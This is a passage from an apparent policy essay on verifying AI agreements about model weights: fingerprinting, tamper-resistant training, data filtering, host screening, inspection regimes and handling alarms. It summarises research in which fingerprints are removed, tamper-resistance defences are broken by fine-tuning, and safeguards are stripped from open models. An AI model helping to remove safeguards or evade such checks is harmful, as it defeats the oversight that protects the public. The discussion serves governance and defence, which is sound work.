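Deliberate removal is a more serious problem. Meaningless strings of words stand out, so whoever runs a stolen model can filter them out before they reach it. *FPEdit* (2025) therefore plants natural-sounding questions by editing a small part of the weights, and reports no false positives in its own tests. But in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that completely bypassed all ten of the recent schemes they targeted, while the models remained useful. A planted fingerprint can catch careless copying, but its absence doesn't prove that a model isn't a copy.

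A related technique, watermarking the weights, may help detect distillation. The watermark makes the model slightly more likely to use certain words, and a student model trained on its answers can inherit this tendency. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector recognised 79–81% of texts from students of two watermarked models and wrongly flagged about 1.4% of texts from students of the same models without the watermark. This works much better than testing a student whose teacher had no watermark, but the developer has to add the watermark before anyone starts copying the model.

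### Training a model to resist training

Tracing happens after the damage, so researchers have also tried to make harmful fine-tuning fail. Tamper-resistant training typically rehearses the attack:

1. A program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on dangerous material, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the copy has learned the dangerous task.
3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have worked less well, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.
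4. It repeats this with many simulated attacks.

In symbols, the program looks for weights *w* that minimise

*U*(*w*) − *λ* × *D*(attack(*w*))

where *U* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *D* is its error on dangerous tasks after the simulated attack, and *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known early method of this kind.

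Casper and colleagues reviewed how such defences have held up. The table adds their figures for data filtering, a defence that works differently.

| Defence | Harmful fine-tuning withstood | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, or "unlearning" that tries to delete knowledge | Dozens of steps at most | Repeated attacks by researchers |
| Tamper-resistant methods, as first reported | Thousands or tens of thousands of examples | Often the methods' own developers |
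| Tamper-resistant methods, as retested | Around several hundred steps | Separate red teams |
| Filtering the original training data | Thousands of steps | The filters' developers |

The gap between the first reports and the retests may be smaller than the units make it look. A training step can use many examples, so at 32 per step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples. Still, the retests broke even methods designed to resist tampering. The defences that survived several rounds of fine-tuning tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

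One likely reason is that each method trains the model against only a narrow range of attacks. A model trained to withstand fine-tuning with one learning rate or kind of data can fail against fine-tuning with another. Casper and colleagues add that nobody has yet properly tested these defences against attackers who use merging, pruning or distillation instead of fine-tuning.

Work from 2026 has not changed this picture much. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because papers differ in their attacks, assumptions and measurements. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 openly released models, some with added defences. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) criticises the defences themselves.

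### Leaving the dangerous material out

Developers can make harmful alteration harder by removing dangerous material, such as detailed texts on biological weapons, from the original training data. An attacker then has to train the model on the subject from scratch, instead of reviving knowledge that safety training had only suppressed.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) took this approach and reports that its filtered models appear to resist more harmful fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried, though it warns that the comparison is rough because studies use different models, data and batch sizes. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, co-wrote their review, so its favourable verdict is not fully independent.

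Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and less well for niche scientific topics. It does little to prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Hacking knowledge may be especially difficult to filter out, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Another team found filtering ineffective when it applied the method to OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the details of the filter probably matter a great deal.

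Even if a filter keeps a model from learning anything about a dangerous subject, the model can still answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or lets it search the web. Some unlearning methods blocked this at first, but fine-tuning undid them.

Attacks are also still cheap. The example fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps costs about $6, so an attack on a model that withstood 5,000 such steps would cost about $30. Finding good training data on the forbidden subject might be harder, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be. It would probably be a small obstacle for a government with its own weapons scientists.

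Both approaches protect only against particular dangerous abilities, so they help very little in enforcing a ban on all modification. Filtering also can't help with existing models unless developers retrain them from scratch.

### The case for releasing weights anyway

An agreement that banned the release of weights to reduce risks would also lose the benefits of open models. Researchers can examine and modify an open model without asking its owner for permission. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the leading ones. Open release also spreads control of the technology beyond a few companies, and people who cannot afford or do not trust a commercial service can run the model themselves.

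Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tool for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that thousands of open text models are available with their safeguards deliberately removed. They estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that holds, a dangerous ability in a closed model today could, within a year, be in a model that anyone can download.

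The parties might reasonably decide whether to allow the release of a model's weights based on how much harm its worst altered version could do. If that harm is small, the benefits of release probably outweigh the loss of control. They probably do not for a model that can break into well-defended networks, because released copies cannot be recalled, whatever is discovered later.

### What an agreement could require of developers and hosts

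Anyone can alter a released model, so a safety test of the original measures little of the risk. An agreement could require the developer to fine-tune its own model for dangerous tasks before release and submit the altered versions for testing too. Approval would then cover both the original and the versions that others could easily make from it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open model whose developer reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

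Before releasing the weights, the developer could also register them, commit to the training order and plant a fingerprint. These steps take few resources compared with training the model, and none of them can be done properly after release.

Releasing the model in stages would give the parties time to find problems while they can still withdraw it. The developer could begin with a small group of testers, or let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. It could also publish most of the layers and keep a few on its servers, so that nobody can run the complete model without the developer. But attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and every answer takes longer because data must travel to and from the servers. Publishing an encrypted model would avoid handing over readable weights, but current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of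 millions of weights, and the example model has over a thousand times as many.

Sites that host models could screen uploads for descendants of models on a restricted list. Comparing weights is the natural method, because the host already has the file. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a test that produces p-values. The test compares one pair of matrices at a time without running the model, so a modest computer is enough.

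Mass screening needs a very strict p-value threshold. If a host compared 100,000 uploads with 50 restricted models, it would make 5 million comparisons. A threshold of 0.05 would produce about 250,000 false alarms, while a threshold of 10^-10 would produce 0.0005 on average. Zhu and colleagues obtained p-values far below 10^-10 for related models, so a host could use that threshold without missing ordinary fine-tunes. The host would still need to check separately for uploads whose owners had shuffled the weights.

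A host that found a match could refuse the upload, ask the uploader what they had changed, or pass the file to the verifier for testing. Casper and colleagues note that large platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break the platforms' rules, so an agreement would probably have to include funding for the extra work. Screening would also miss anyone who downloads an approved model, fine-tunes it on a private server and never uploads the result.

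## Combining the checks and responding to an alarm

An inspection system for a rule on model weights has to combine many of these checks, because each misses some forms of cheating that another may detect. Replaying recorded answers can reveal an altered model at a declared site but not one on a private server. An informant might reveal the private server.

Suppose that an altered model on a declared site has to get past two independent checks, one with a 60% chance of detecting it and one with a 50% chance. The chance that at least one of them detects it is

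1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 80%

But a cheat can choose where to break the rule. If using an undeclared server carries only a 5% risk of discovery, the cheat will use that server, and raising the 80% to 99% achieves nothing. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest part. They divide the verifier's work into four tasks:

- confirming that the declared computing jobs ran as the prover described them
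- confirming that those jobs obeyed the rules
- ruling out other large jobs on declared computers
- ruling out large undeclared data centres

For a rule on weights, the search for undeclared computers is the weakest part, since one server is enough to fine-tune a copy.

### Three designs for an inspection system

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. The technical layers are security features inside the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer, once complete, should cover all four tasks by itself, so the system should still work if a chip is sabotaged or staff are too loyal to reveal a breach.

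They designed the layers for very large jobs. They think only chip features and network taps might also work for small-scale use of a leading model, and only if its weights stay encrypted except on monitored chips. They expect sensors to miss a small job because it would fall within the margin of error, and human sources to miss it because it needs so few people.

Baker and colleagues do not say when the verification layers would be ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but a state could probably get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The most thorough network taps would require redesigning the hardware that connects the chips. Precise monitoring might also require one device per chip, or millions in total.

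Harack and colleagues propose installing single-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and building a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run private computations. They pessimistically assume that developers can train a large model across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that the rules may have to cover that work. Planning for small sites makes their design better suited to fine-tuning than one that covers only giant data centres. Their appendices also include a model registry and attestation of a model's fingerprint.

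According to a report published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing if an agreement began today, but states could do so after five years of serious effort. The report also judges that confidential computing already allows credible checks on low-sensitivity computations at a limited scale.

MIRI's researchers rely more on physical access. Scher and Thiergart consider many of the ideal technical methods not yet feasible, but argue that inspections of data centres can often replace them. MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require the tracking of AI chips and restrict both large training runs and dangerous research. For a rule on weights, chip tracking is the most useful part because it makes undeclared servers harder to assemble, but it would miss any server hidden before tracking began.

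| Design | Main use for a rule on weights | Main assumption | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Several independent ways to catch the same breach | A breach takes thousands of chips for months | Human layers soon; no date for technical ones |
| Monitoring devices and a jointly verified data centre (Harack and colleagues) | Private checks that extend to small sites | States will pay for new equipment and let the other side inspect it | About five years of serious effort |
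| Inspections and chip tracking (Scher and Thiergart; Scher and colleagues) | Fewer undeclared computers | States will accept intrusive access | Can begin before the best technology is ready |

The designs fit together fairly well. Parties could begin with declarations, inspections and whistleblower programmes, and add taps and a joint data centre once these had survived serious attacks. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots, then letting the best available attackers try to break the equipment, and only then manufacturing it in quantity.

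Funding so far suggests that this work has barely started. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure hardware, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of hardware mechanisms, some of them unrelated to verification. The *AI 2040* scenario puts the cost of the first monitoring hardware alone at a few billion dollars, more than a hundred times as much.

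The parties also have to choose who does the verifying. Each state could inspect the other directly, which would be quicker to set up and would let it use its own intelligence agencies. A third party might seem less likely to steal secrets, but would lack those agencies' sources. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

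### What people can report

Human sources are most valuable where the verifier has no equipment, as with hidden copies and undeclared servers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections alongside software and hardware as a way to verify what AI developers do.

Baker and colleagues outline a programme in which employees regularly meet the verifier in person, so attending a meeting doesn't mark anyone out as an informant. Each employee can first use a computer to read what the company has declared about their own work. A representative of each side supervises the computer, but neither can see the screen, so the verifier doesn't learn the company's secrets and the company can't see what the employee is reading. An engineer who worked on two training runs in March but finds only one listed knows that the declaration is false.

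Financial rewards would encourage people to report violations, but also to invent them. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only when other evidence confirms the report. They would also let the verifier interview staff who have not volunteered information, on a narrow list of agreed topics, because people telling the same lie may contradict one another. They advise against developing better lie detectors, which governments could easily abuse.

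Developing a new model involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning a stolen or hidden copy might involve only two people, and automation could shrink the larger teams. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. The developer could remove this behaviour, but that would still require some people, who might disclose it.

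Intelligence agencies do not need the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may refuse to reveal its source, and other countries then have to take its word. A tip is therefore more useful as a reason to inspect a particular building than as proof of a breach. If inspectors find an undeclared server there, they can hash its weights and test whether those weights descend from the registered model.

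### From a mismatch to a verdict

Suppose that the sealed room replays an answer that a company recorded on Tuesday and gets numbers that differ from the log. An altered model could explain the mismatch, and so could a faulty chip. Using the responses that Baker and colleagues suggest for ambiguous findings, the parties might proceed as follows:

1. The verifier repeats the replay on different computers. If the numbers now match, the fault was in the checking equipment.
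2. If they still differ, both sides look for ordinary causes, such as the wrong batch size in the log or a chip with a history of errors.
3. The company explains what it thinks happened to a standing commission of technical experts from both sides. Studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful.
4. The verifier replays many more answers from the same server and the same week.
5. If doubt remains, the company discloses more. Its own employees check the records first, and the verifier's inspectors may eventually read the code.
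6. The parties decide whether there was a breach, who was responsible, and what the penalty should be.

Replaying more answers is probably the most informative step. A stray particle usually causes a mismatch in one record, while broad retraining of the weights would cause mismatches in almost every record from that server. If another 100 answers all match, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the server's answers are false. A change that affects only rare requests could still go undetected, so the verifier should include requests similar to the one that failed.

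Working through these steps gradually protects the company's secrets, but it also gives a cheating company more time. If the suspected model could break into foreign networks, waiting two weeks for an explanation would be reckless. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the verifier demand that the suspect computers be temporarily paused. A pause could be expensive for an honest company, so the parties should agree beforehand on how strong the evidence must be and who pays if the suspicion proves false.

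Even clear evidence that a model was altered does not show who ordered the change. It might have been a single employee, the company, a customer renting its computers, or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report breaches, so that a cloud company's or government's failure to report one would suggest that it was complicit. A cloud company should notice a large breach on its own machines before a foreign verifier does. This reasoning works poorly for small breaches, since a government may not know about a three-hour run on one server. Investigators would then have to use access logs, training records and interviews to establish who was involved.

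### How many alarms would be false

A verifier that makes 10,000 checks a day needs a remarkably low error rate:

- At one error in 10,000 checks, it gets 10,000 / 10,000 = 1 false alarm a day.
- At one error in a million checks, it gets 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 a day, or one every hundred days.

The error rate also determines how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose one recorded answer in a million comes from an altered model and every such answer fails its check. In a year of 3.65 million checks, the verifier can expect three or four real alarms.

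| Errors per check | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 365 | 3.65 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36.5 | 3.65 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 50% |

Repeating a failed check removes most errors made by the verifier's own computers. If each replay goes wrong independently once in 10,000 times, two in a row go wrong once in 100 million, which at this pace is one false alarm in 27 years. But a fault in the checking software would affect both replays. Repetition also doesn't help if the company's chip made the error while answering the customer, because the log then contains the wrong numbers and no correct replay will match it.

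Estimates of how often chips make such errors differ by a factor of thousands. Suppose an average answer from the example model takes 17 seconds of a chip's time, and each fault spoils one answer. At the highest rate given earlier for silent faults, one in 10,000 GPU-hours, the verifier would find a spoiled record about every seven months. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours, and at that rate the verifier would find one spoiled record in nearly 2,000 years. Those studies counted only memory errors, so the true figure is probably much closer to seven months. When the parties measure the rate beforehand, as Cankaya proposes, both should watch so that neither can exaggerate it.

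### Why an excuse weakens the deterrent

The earlier condition for deterring a covert adversary, *p* × *C* > *G*, assumes that everyone believes an alarm. If the state can blame a broken machine, the condition becomes

*p* × *q* × *C* > *G*

where *q* is the chance that the parties treat an alarm as cheating. Suppose that getting caught costs five times what cheating gains, and that the chance of an alarm is 80%. If everyone believes the alarm, the expected cost is 0.8 × 5 = 4 times the gain, and cheating is a bad bet. If the state can blame a fault successfully four times out of five, the expected cost falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.8 times the gain, and cheating pays.

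Frequent false alarms make it easier to pass off a breach as a fault. If an honest site averages one false alarm a day, or about 30 a month, three real breaches would bring the total to only 33, which would not look suspicious. If an honest site averages one every hundred days, three or more would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of months. A third alarm within a month would therefore be strong evidence of a breach, even if each alarm had a plausible explanation. For this reason, a verifier should keep a record of alarms even after they have been explained.

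Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a state cannot commit one large violation through many ambiguous small ones. This would punish some honest faults, so a modest penalty, such as more frequent inspections for six months, seems fairer than sanctions. It would also give an honest party a reason to maintain its equipment.

### What arms control suggests

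A model's fingerprint shows only that something has changed, whereas arms-control inspectors could use physical measurements to tell apart two similar Soviet missiles. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts that the missiles had an identical first stage, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of them.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how cooperation on arms control is affected when a technology has both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows its comparison of missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed in place and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and inspecting it may reveal commercial secrets. AI data centres are as visible as silos, but the chips inside are more like fermenters, because the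 same server can answer customers' queries in the morning and fine-tune a forbidden model in the afternoon.

Daley mainly warns of a feedback loop. Inspections expose secrets, so the inspected state restricts access. Restricted access leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which would expose more secrets. Better analysis can make this worse, because even a list of passed and failed checks might reveal how busy a data centre is or how often a developer registers a new model, particularly if a rival combines it with satellite images and hiring records.

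As a remedy, he proposes letting the inspected party confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and testing how much someone could learn by combining many of their reports. The sealed room described earlier is an attempt at this. He doubts that such measures can break the loop completely, and nobody has shown that they work against a state across a whole inspection system.

How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismology alone. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Parties to an AI agreement will have the same argument about false-alarm rates and the number of checks. They could also leave out what they can't check well, for instance by freezing only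 models on declared sites.

Joint technical work can start before governments agree on limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that were later used in the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of testing, which each country might begin separately.

Baker (2023) is more hopeful, concluding in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. However, he is considering development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Daley's example is also easier to verify than a freeze on weights, because states need only declare large training runs and let others monitor them. Small updates would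 need closer inspection, which makes Daley's feedback loop harder to escape. Such updates can also finish before anyone responds, and Daley points out that detecting a run after someone has copied the model gives no warning.

### The sceptics' case

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese government would protect its own. They also think China favours regulation because it is behind and would benefit if everyone slowed down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the argument more briefly, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

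Distrust alone is not a good objection to verification, which exists for parties that expect each other to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that weights and GPU-hours are not "amenable to inspections" is close to true for hidden copies, but it is too broad, because a verifier can inspect the weights at a declared site if both sides accept the equipment. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing this claim from a conversation with one of them. That doesn't make the claim wrong, but the section does not examine any of the technical proposals.

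Their evidence about chips is stronger. They cite Singapore's charges against three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Chip tracking would have to work much better than today's export controls. Their own proposal to deny advanced chips to China faces the same difficulty, since the United States would need to know where the chips went.

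The hardest objection to answer is that detecting a breach doesn't ensure enforcement. Other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did too little to stop it. Even a perfect replay system wouldn't stop a breach if governments chose to ignore its results. The parties can agree on penalties in advance, but they can't guarantee that a future government will impose them.

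Verification could also do harm when it works. Baker and colleagues warn that it could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit monitoring to large data centres and require several parties to approve any action that shuts computers down. Requiring several approvals would suit a rule on weights well, but monitoring only large sites would not be enough, because someone could break the rule using a small server. Covering every such server would mean monitoring universities, small companies and perhaps people at home, and the drawbacks could well outweigh the benefit of catching a few more fine-tuning runs.

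### What Washington and Beijing might accept

The United States and China are still far from an agreement of this kind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggests that the incident channel and the other limited results of September's summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that three US agencies also accused six Chinese firms in September of copying American models through distillation. China denied the accusation.

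Neither the US nor the Chinese government yet has the domestic laws and institutions needed to carry out these checks and respond to an alarm. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* notes that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has broader power over its companies but divides oversight among several bodies. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that current rules give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory.

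Some people in both the US and China are interested in preparing for verification. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the government use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that AI safety should be demonstrable.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries could do research that both trust. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries would accept will take further research and testing, along with talks with public authorities and industry.

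Joint tests could begin with an openly released model, so that neither side would have to reveal secret weights. One team could alter the model without telling the inspectors how, add some ordinary hardware faults, and record how often the inspectors distinguished the alterations from the faults. Both governments would then have measured detection and false-alarm rates before they had to negotiate over them.
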